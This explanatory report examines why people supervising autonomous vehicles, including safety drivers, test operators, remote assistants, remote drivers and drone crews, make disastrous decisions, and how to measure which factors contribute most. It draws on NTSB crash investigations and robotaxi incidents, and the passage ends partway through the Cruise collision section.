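# Why people supervising autonomous vehicles make disastrous decisions: the human and organisational factors, and how to measure them

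## Who supervises autonomous vehicles, and what it means for a factor to contribute most

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck, aircraft or other craft that can steer itself for all or part of a journey. Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver in several American cities, driverless trucks haul freight, and armed forces fly drones from bases thousands of kilometres away. Nearly all of these vehicles still depend on people, who may watch the road from the driver's seat, answer questions the software sends to a control room, or approve a missile strike based on video. When one of these people decides badly, others can die. Several factors usually contribute to such a decision, some in the person and some in the work the employer has set, and it is hard to tell which matters most.

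In this report, a supervisor is any person responsible for watching, advising, overriding or commanding an autonomous vehicle, on board or remotely. A human-vehicle organisation consists of the supervisors, vehicles, managers and rules that together determine what the vehicles do. The wider term is necessary because supervisors seldom choose their own working conditions, such as the length of the shift, the number of vehicles per person and what the screen shows.

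### The supervising jobs

The usual terms for road vehicles come from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here. At Level 2, the system controls steering and speed together, while the driver must watch the road throughout and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as particular roads, weather and hours of the day, which engineers call the operational design domain. The driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the system can also deal with its own failures under those conditions, by stopping if necessary, so nobody needs to be at the wheel.

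The driver of a partly automated car, at Level 2 or 3, has the best view and the widest powers of any supervisor, because she sees the road directly and can brake or otherwise overrule the system at any time. But she may not be ready to act. If she has to look up and work out what is happening before she brakes, she can take several seconds, and at 100 km/h the car travels 28 metres in each one. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety organisation, listed automated vehicles in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* as a test-bed for ways of passing control between machine and person.

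A test operator also sits in the driver's seat, but the company pays the operator to catch errors in a system that it hopes will one day drive alone. The operator can see the road, often along with a display of what the software has detected, and can brake or steer immediately. The company's instructions determine when the operator should intervene and whether a second person rides along. The SAE levels can mislead here because engineers assign them by what the designers intend the system to do. A prototype robotaxi therefore counts as Level 4 even while its operator has to watch the road as closely as any Level 2 driver.

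The remote assistant works at a desk and helps vehicles that may have nobody at the wheel. Seven companies described the job in early 2026, in answer to questions from US senator Edward Markey: Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work mainly on passenger vehicles. Typically, the software encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request. The assistant views the scene through the vehicle's exterior cameras and, at Zoox, also sees the software's planned next move. The assistant may answer a question, approve a plan or suggest another path. At Waymo the exchange usually lasts seconds, after which the assistant returns to a pool and receives the next request from another car. Waymo's assistants do not monitor vehicles, singly or in groups, between requests, and Waymo says the software resolves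 most of its requests itself before anyone answers.

The companies, except Tesla, say that these staff cannot drive the vehicle. Tangermann objected in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that they still make major decisions about where it goes next. Both descriptions are fair, because an assistant can send a car down the wrong lane but cannot stop a collision that is one second away. Waymo acknowledges in its letter that its requests do not serve to prevent collisions in real time and that the software has to do that alone.

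The remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates, usually from a station with screens, a wheel and pedals, and sees the road only through cameras and a wireless link. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a comparison of the seven companies' answers by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. Tesla allows its remote staff to take direct control only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less. It then caps the speed at 10 miles per hour, at which the car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

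Military drones have crews. On the larger American types, a pilot directs the aircraft and a sensor operator aims the camera and the laser that guides a missile, while intelligence analysts elsewhere watch the same video. The crew may watch a person from directly above for hours without learning who it is. They can fire a missile and may be able to steer it away for some seconds after launch. They generally need permission to fire from a commander, who may be watching the video or may only have heard someone describe it. The commander can refuse permission or call off the strike, but does not operate the controls and has to rely on what the crew and analysts report.

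### Remote assistance and remote driving

The difference between remote assistance and remote driving determines who is supposed to prevent a crash, though people often treat the two as one job in public debate. Under the SAE definitions, remote assistance means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice, in response to an event, so that it can continue a trip. Remote driving means performing some or all of the driving task in real time from a distance. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) proposed a sharper test in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and acts on the steering and brakes. If a person's input enters at the sensing or planning stage, the software is still driving and the person is assisting, but if the input goes straight to the controls, the person is driving.

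On this test, a person using a remote steering wheel and pedals can still be assisting rather than driving. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has stopped before a shadow it cannot interpret. The person steers as if to drive straight over it, and the software treats the movement only as confirmation that the shadow is harmless. A tool that Waymo keeps in reserve is harder to classify. A specially trained agent could use it to prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to clear a lane on a fast road. Waymo does not count this as remote driving and reports that nobody has used the tool outside training.

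All seven companies gave assurances that the software will refuse dangerous advice, but there are two reasons to doubt that this makes the assistant's errors harmless. First, some advice takes a vehicle beyond the conditions it was built for. Shi and colleagues point out that when an assistant declares an area drivable, the software may disregard an object it had detected there, and its collision avoidance may suffer. They argue that the assistant must then keep watching until the vehicle is back within those conditions. May Mobility's assistants give this kind of advice when they approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Second, and more generally, a car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for a cyclist or a wall, but it cannot as easily check an answer it requested because its own reading of the scene was uncertain.

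The connection can also fail while a person is guiding a vehicle remotely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls for a person, who guides it in. If the connection then degrades, the person can no longer control the car properly, and the software may be unable to stop it safely because the car is already outside the conditions the software was designed for. The car could hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. In an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line after losing the connection could not be considered safe on an urban road with traffic behind. The 2026 paper proposes letting people guide a vehicle only where it can reach a safe stop without them.

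Whether remote driving or remote assistance is safer is still an open question. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that a remote driver can take over a moving truck before it reaches roadworks, whereas a remote assistant can help only once the truck has stopped, which disrupts traffic. But remote driving needs a faster and steadier connection. They compare the two by reasoning about types of road and traffic, without a trial of either system, and Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving.

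### What makes a decision disastrous

A disastrous decision is an act or omission by a person in the human-vehicle organisation that led, or could readily have led, to death or grave injury, and that was avoidable with information or capacity the organisation had. The definition includes omissions because a supervisor's worst mistake is often to do nothing. Managers can also make disastrous decisions, for example by setting a rota that leaves one tired person in charge of too many vehicles, weeks before anyone is hurt. The definition excludes bad luck, such as the death of a child who runs out from behind a van when no driver, sensor or rule could have made a difference.

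Because the definition includes the words "could readily have led", a decision can meet it even if no harm follows. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No crash followed, but the answer was wrong and might have killed a child who was crossing at that moment. Whether it meets the whole definition depends on what the assistant's screen showed and how much time there was to look. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so human drivers at the scene made the same error.

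A sound decision can also be followed by a crash, as when a supervisor stops a car for a good reason and a speeding driver runs into the back of it. A study that counts only crashes will include this decision and miss the bad one in Austin. It will also have far fewer cases, because most bad decisions on the road don't lead to a crash. Counting the decisions themselves avoids both problems, but researchers must then judge in each case what could readily have followed.

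### The candidate factors

A contributing factor is any condition that made the disastrous decision more likely, whether or not it would have been enough on its own. The most obvious is inattention, when the supervisor is looking elsewhere or looking without taking anything in. One of its several causes is automation complacency, the habit of checking a system too little because it has usually worked.

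Overload and underload are both matters of workload, the demand that tasks place on a person's time and attention relative to what that person can supply. An overloaded assistant has three cars waiting and answers the first one hastily. An underloaded test operator is slow to notice a change after two hours with nothing to do. Researchers often measure utilisation instead, which is the fraction of working time a supervisor spends on tasks. A supervisor who handles twenty requests an hour at ninety seconds each is busy for thirty minutes, a utilisation of 50 per cent. Utilisation is easier to record than workload but misses part of it, because ninety seconds on a crash scene and ninety seconds on a double-parked van tire a person differently.

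Such figures are hard for outsiders to obtain. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, although the whole fleet is presumably never on the road at once. Calculating utilisation from that ratio requires knowing how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

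Missing or false information includes a camera view that does not show a school bus's stop arm, video that arrives late, and an intelligence report that identifies the wrong house. It leads to bad decisions by weakening situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a scene, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Each of these can fail separately. For example, a driver may see a pedestrian but not consider that she is about to step off the kerb. The remedy depends on which part fails, since a sharper camera helps perception but may not improve foresight.

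Authority is unclear when nobody is sure whose decision it is, or when the person allowed to decide cannot in practice change what happens. Two people watching one vehicle can each assume the other will speak up. Motional, for instance, typically runs its cars with both a person on board and remote staff.

The remaining candidates, poor training and company pressure, are the employer's responsibility. The letters to the senator show that practice differs widely. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, day and night, with lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's shifts last seven hours and 45 minutes, with ten minutes off for every 75 worked. Training at Motional takes about 60 days, and Waymo makes its agents requalify every six months. The way a company measures performance can also create pressure. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and withdraws an agent's certification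 immediately after a mistake. Motional records how long an agent takes to connect and resolve a request. Managers have good reasons for these measures, since a stopped car blocks traffic, but timing agents also gives them a reason to spend less time looking before they answer. The letters contain no evidence on whether longer shifts or timing responses leads to more wrong answers.

### Three meanings of "greatest contribution"

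The claim that one of these factors "contributes most" can mean three different things, and which factor ranks first can depend on the meaning.

"Contributes most" can mean that the factor appears most often in accidents. This figure is the easiest to get, because accident reports supply it, but it is also the weakest. If supervisors are under time pressure in 90 per cent of accidents and in 90 per cent of ordinary shifts that end well, the figure is no evidence that time pressure does any harm.

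Contributing most can mean multiplying the chance of error the most. A supervisor who has fallen asleep is many times more likely to miss a pedestrian than one who is awake. But sleep on duty may be so rare that preventing it entirely would save few lives.

The third meaning combines the other two considerations. The attributable share of a factor is the fraction of disastrous decisions that would not have happened without it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity, under the name of population attributable fraction, to estimate how many cases of a disease a population would be spared if nobody smoked. The formula is

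share = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1)),

where p is how often the factor is present in the work as a whole and R is the number by which it multiplies the risk of error.

The formula follows from counting errors. If the chance of error is 1 per cent when a factor is absent, 1,000 decisions without the factor produce 10 errors on average. If the factor doubles the risk and is present 60 per cent of the time, the 600 decisions it affects produce 12 errors and the other 400 produce 4. The factor therefore accounts for 6 of the 16 errors, or 37.5 per cent. If a different factor multiplies the risk by ten but is present only 2 per cent of the time, the 20 decisions it affects produce 2 errors and the other 980 produce 9.8. That factor accounts for 1.8 of the 11.8 errors, or about 15 per cent.

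| | Common, mild factor | Rare, strong factor |
|---|---|---|
| Present in all decisions (p) | 60% | 2% |
| Multiplies the risk by (R) | 2 | 10 |
| Present among the errors | 75% | about 17% |
| Attributable share | 37.5% | about 15% |

Ranking by risk multiplier puts the rare factor far ahead, but the common, mild factor has more than twice its attributable share. Counting how often a factor is present among the errors can also overstate its contribution. In the table, the mild factor is present in three out of four errors, but half of those would have happened anyway.

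The attributable share is the right measure for deciding what to change first, but it is also the hardest to estimate. Accident files contain only the errors, so estimating p requires observing ordinary work in which nothing goes wrong. Estimating R requires comparing error rates with and without the factor while other things stay equal. If tired supervisors mostly work at night, a raw comparison will attribute the effects of darkness to fatigue. The measure also assumes that removing a factor does not introduce another harmful one. This is doubtful for overload, because supervisors become bored if a manager cuts the number of requests far enough.

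The shares of errors due to each factor can add up to more than 100 per cent, because one error may need two factors at once. In a hypothetical set of ten wrong answers by remote assistants, four needed both a poor picture and a hurried assistant, so removing either condition would have prevented them. Three needed only the poor picture, two needed only the hurry, and one would have happened regardless. Better pictures would have prevented seven of the ten errors and more time would have prevented six, so the shares are 70 and 60 per cent, which add up to 130. Fixing both would have prevented nine errors, because the four that needed both conditions are counted in both shares. A company that can afford only one remedy should therefore compare costs as well as shares. If extra time is much cheaper than new cameras, it may be the better purchase even though the poor picture has the larger share.

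## Crash investigations with a driver or test operator on board

Accident inquiries give the most detailed evidence of how a supervisor makes a disastrous decision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, conducts the main inquiries into road vehicle accidents in the United States. Its investigators extract the vehicle's data, interview the people involved and study the site. The board then states a probable cause, usually lists contributing factors, and issues recommendations, but it does not assign legal blame.

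### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and video from a camera that faced the operator.

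| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has detected nothing yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
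| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle directly in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer left |
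| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software detected an object 4.4 seconds before it identified any danger. Much of the delay arose because, whenever the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions and predicted her path as if she were a new object with no known direction of travel. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although operators met them routinely and Uber trained operators to look out for them.

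When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay to prevent false alarms from causing needless hard braking, and it relied on the operator to act in the meantime. But the software did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg, because Uber's settings also limited how quickly braking could build up. Deceleration could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the permitted maximum of 7 would have taken 1.4 seconds. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

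The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that their radar systems used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

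The operator had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. The streaming provider's records show that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators log events, but the tablet recorded no touches at that point. The phone was outside the cabin camera's view, so the finding that it distracted her rests on the direction of her gaze and the streaming records, which together are strong evidence.

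The NTSB also calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash, although such a driver might have missed her at first because the car was still coming out of a bend. The board found no sign of fatigue and judged the operator's training and knowledge of the system adequate. It ruled out drugs on weaker evidence, because a police specialist who examined the operator saw no reason to test her and Uber ignored its own policy of testing operators after a crash.

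### Uber's management and the state's oversight

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over while the other logged events on a laptop. When a tablet made logging simpler, Uber merged the two jobs, which allowed it to run more cars. The single operator then had to look away from the road occasionally to log events, and had no colleague to notice a hazard or object to phone use. Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

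Supervisors could have checked the cabin recordings but rarely did, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The group had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

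Arizona did not require companies testing with a person on board to submit an application or safety plan, so Uber submitted neither. California reviewed applications before issuing permits. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, other companies could still test there under the same conditions Uber had.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's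 insufficient oversight.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

### Crashes with driver-assistance systems

The owner of a partly automated car has no employer to check on her. The manufacturer decides how closely the car monitors her and how long she can look away before it warns her.

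The early cases involved Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, another steered out of its lane and hit a highway barrier, and its driver also died. Insurance Journal (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary findings that the Mountain View driver's hands were off the wheel for the last six seconds before the crash, and that the car sped up from 62 to nearly 71 mph in the last three. Hands off the wheel are weak evidence of inattention, since a driver can watch the road with his hands in his lap. By its final report in 2020, the board also had phone records that suggested the driver had been playing a game.

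The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 Autopilot crashes in an investigation it closed in April 2024. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver's fault. Of the remaining 467, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In another 145 the car left a slippery road, and in the other 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automatic steering. The drivers in this last group may have been attentive but mistaken about who was steering, and a warning to watch the road would not have corrected that mistake.

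NHTSA is separately investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which also requires a driver to supervise it, performs in poor visibility. The agency upgraded that inquiry to an engineering analysis after nine reported crashes, one of them fatal.

The latest full investigation, the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), covers two crashes of the Ford Mustang Mach-E. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. On the night of 24 February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, one Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of an interstate, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither it nor its driver braked. The driver of a car ahead had just swerved around the Honda, which suggests that someone watching the road could have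 avoided it.

A camera on the Ford's steering column tracked the driver's gaze. In the last five seconds he looked ahead three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total, and spent the rest of the time looking at the central screen. He told police that he had been following directions to a charging station. Ford's monitoring software classified him as attentive and gave no warning. It was designed to warn a driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In a still image from two seconds before impact, the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. He may have been blinking or sleepy, and Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness.

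The driver may also have lacked information about what the car could do. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way to prevent false braking for signs and bridges, but did not state this limitation in the owner's manual. Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that can operate at higher speeds, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to react to a stationary car in conditions like these.

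Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both of their drivers. The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver and that she had probably been using her phone. Ford's camera system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. BlueCruise could also run without the car's speed-limiting function, and even that function let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. Prosecutors charged the Ford's driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 Newsday reported that the case had no trial date.

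According to KVIA, Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the board's criticisms of the system's design, because a monitoring system can work as designed and still classify a driver as attentive when he has barely looked at the road.

### An override in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had engaged Full Self-Driving. But the car's data also show that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was going faster than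 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

In the Tempe and BlueCruise crashes the supervisor intervened too late or not at all, whereas in this crash the driver's intervention appears to have been the error. Investigators have not yet established why he pressed the pedal. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he told police that he had passed out, and his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches suggest impatience with the software, but they do not prove that he pressed the pedal deliberately. If he was unconscious, a medical emergency would explain the crash better than poor judgement. Notebookcheck reported that he faces a manslaughter charge. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so headlines saying it has attributed the crash to the driver are premature.

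The case also shows that a first report can mislead. Local authorities initially said the driving system was engaged at the time of the crash, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. A researcher relying on that statement could have recorded that the driver failed to intervene, which is nearly the opposite of what the car's data show.

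### Probable cause and contributing factors

In its Tempe finding, the NTSB put the operator's failure to monitor first, even though it accepted that people are "very poor" at monitoring an automated system for failures. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that Uber's managers had become complacent too, because testing had gone well enough for them to do without the second person. If the operator's lapse was predictable, the managers who relied on her alone arguably made the more important mistake.

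One can read the probable cause in Tempe as the failure that immediately led to the collision, and the contributing factors as the reasons that failure was likely and nothing compensated for it. On this reading, the order in which the board listed them is little guide to what to change first. The board's recommendations support this, since all six went to Uber, government bodies and the association of state motor-vehicle administrators, and none to operators.

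This is a good defence of the Tempe finding, but the two categories are still unreliable for ranking factors because the board does not distinguish between them consistently.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors | Main evidence about the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Truck driver's failure to give way; car driver's inattention from overreliance on Autopilot | Autopilot's design, which allowed long disengagement | Hands on the wheel for about 25 seconds of 37 minutes on Autopilot |
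| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot's steering into the area beside an exit lane; driver's distraction and overreliance | Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers | Steering-wheel sensor, phone records |
| Tempe, 2018 | Operator's failure to monitor because of her phone | Uber's risk assessment, oversight and lack of measures against complacency; pedestrian's crossing; Arizona's oversight | Cabin video, streaming records |
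| San Antonio, 2024 | Driver's distraction, probably by navigation, from overreliance | Car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda; Honda's position in the lane | Gaze data, driver's account |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Driver's impairment and distraction, with overreliance and misuse | Speeding; Ford's poor integration of speed control | Recorded speed, absence of braking or steering |
| Katy, 2026 | Not yet determined | Not yet determined | Accelerator data |

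The NTSB listed weak driver monitoring as a contributing factor in the Mountain View crash. In the San Antonio crash, the monitoring system had rated a distracted driver attentive, but the board included weak monitoring in its safety findings and not in its formal statement of cause. The board made overreliance part of the probable cause of both BlueCruise crashes, yet used the word "contributed" in the title of its press release, "Automation Overreliance Contributed to Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes". A tally of probable causes across these reports will therefore partly reflect differences in drafting.

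Complacency is also an uncertain explanation for the Tempe operator's distraction. The board called the distraction a typical effect of complacency, and Landsberg pointed out that the operator had already completed the route 73 times, but nobody measured how much she trusted the car. She began streaming a show at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull drive. Earlier uneventful trips may have taught her that she could watch safely, or she may have ignored the rule from the beginning. Making the job less monotonous might help in the first case, while regular checks of the recordings would probably help in both.

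### What one investigation can establish

A good investigation can establish the order of events and identify the safeguards that would have prevented the crash. In Tempe, either an attentive operator or the factory braking would probably have prevented the death. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because any one of these remedies would probably have been enough, we cannot tell from this crash alone which would prevent the most deaths across a fleet.

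Ranking them would also require records of uneventful driving, which are needed to estimate the share of crashes attributable to each, and the NTSB report includes little of this. On her first lap that evening, the operator looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but supervisors had reviewed too few recordings, mostly after complaints, so the 18 offenders they found are weak evidence of how common the habit was.

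The board's analysis of the decision to remove the second operator has the same gap. The board argued persuasively that a colleague could have spotted the hazard or reminded the driver of her duties, but it had no data comparing missed hazards in cars with one and two people aboard. Two people may also distract each other.

Investigators can also study only the crashes they hear about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum.

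## Incidents with robotaxis supported by remote staff

When a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, its company holds most of the evidence about any human decision behind an accident. The company's systems record the software's requests, what appeared on the remote assistant's screen and how long the answer took. Outsiders depend on what investigators and regulators can extract and on what the company volunteers. Enough has become public since 2023 to examine a wrong answer by a remote assistant, several crashes by remote drivers, the way one company's managers handled a serious injury, and an evening when staff could not keep up with requests for help.

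### The school bus in Austin

The clearest public example of an error by a remote assistant occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, when an assistant wrongly answered "No" to a question from a Waymo car. The NTSB describes the sequence in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video.

At about 7:55 am, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty eastbound Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three westbound cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a query to remote staff asking whether this was a school bus with active signals, and before the answer came, a fourth car passed the Waymo car in the next lane. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".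 The Waymo car then drove past the stop arms, and the car behind it did the same.

The software handled the scene correctly until the remote staff's answer arrived. Waiting for the bus to leave would have caused a short delay. The car accepted the wrong answer, although the companies say their software will reject dangerous advice. Presumably it had little information of its own to check the answer against.

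The NTSB does not describe what the assistant could see. Waymo's assistants generally get live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, so the flashing lights of a bus in daylight should have been visible unless passing traffic blocked the camera or the assistant looked too briefly. The assistant may also have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading. These explanations call for different remedies, but the NTSB does not report how long the assistant looked, how many other requests were waiting or what training the assistant had received. It is less likely that the assistant did not know what the red lights meant or could not tell that they were red, because Waymo requires its assistants to hold driving licences and tests them for colour blindness.

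The remote worker's distance from the car probably played no part. This answer came from Michigan, whereas politicians had objected mainly to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. The car was also standing still, so a fraction of a second's delay in the video would hardly have mattered.

Waymo's managers already had warnings about school buses. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), and on 10 December Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, reports that the school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours and that Waymo refused. He points out that the company could also have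 put safety drivers in the cars. The managers could weigh a record of repeated violations, whereas the remote assistant may have had only seconds to decide.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause in the Austin case, which its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed as ongoing in mid-2026. The board is also examining a pass on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. NHTSA's inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation of the software's behaviour on 17 October 2025, almost three months before the assistant's mistake.

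### Tesla's remote drivers

In July 2025, soon after Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, one of its cars stopped on a street and would not move forward. The safety monitor, an employee who rides in the car to watch it, asked for help. A remote driver took control, gradually sped up, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). Electrek reported that the car was moving at 8 mph and that one person had an injury that did not require a hospital stay. In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver who took over hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.

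Both speeds are just under Tesla's 10 mph cap for remote driving, which probably limited the harm. A poor view to the side, or a remote driver who had not yet worked out where the car was, seems a more likely cause of the collisions than a slow video link, though Tesla has not published what the drivers saw. At such low speeds, a delay of 300 milliseconds might make a driver misjudge a tight gap, but it would be unlikely to make them mistake a fence for a road.

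The monitors' failure to brake is harder to explain. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that they were behind the wheel in both cars, with no passengers on board. If so, each could see the obstacle directly and could have braked, at a speed that left more time to react than most drivers get. Each monitor, having asked for help, may have assumed that the remote driver was now in charge. The Office of Senator Markey argues that a car without a human backup needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than a car with one. That is reasonable, but the Austin crashes suggest that a human backup provides less protection after handing the problem to someone else.

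Another crash, in Houston, became public in July 2026. Tesla's federal report listed the driver as "Remote (Commercial / Test)" (Electrek, 2026). Nobody was hurt and the car did not need a tow, according to ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report*.

It was the first time in 22 crash reports that Tesla had used that entry. In the others it had left the field blank or listed someone in the car, and until May 2026 it had also blacked out the written descriptions. A researcher relying on the field would therefore have counted only one of the three crashes under remote driving. Those three are about 14 per cent of the 22, which is not evidence that remote drivers are worse than the software, even if the share looks high for something Tesla calls a last resort. Remote drivers take over only when the software is already stuck, often in an awkward spot. To compare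 the two, we would need to know how many times remote drivers freed a stuck car without hitting anything.

### The Cruise collision

The most serious injury in this group occurred in central San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and then dragged her. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what the company told officials and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into what the car did.

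The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached the woman and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The car then stopped for less than a tenth of a second, moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. Just before the impact, only her raised leg had been in view of the relevant laser sensors, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge. It stopped when the software detected that the wheels were turning at different rates and registered a fault. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

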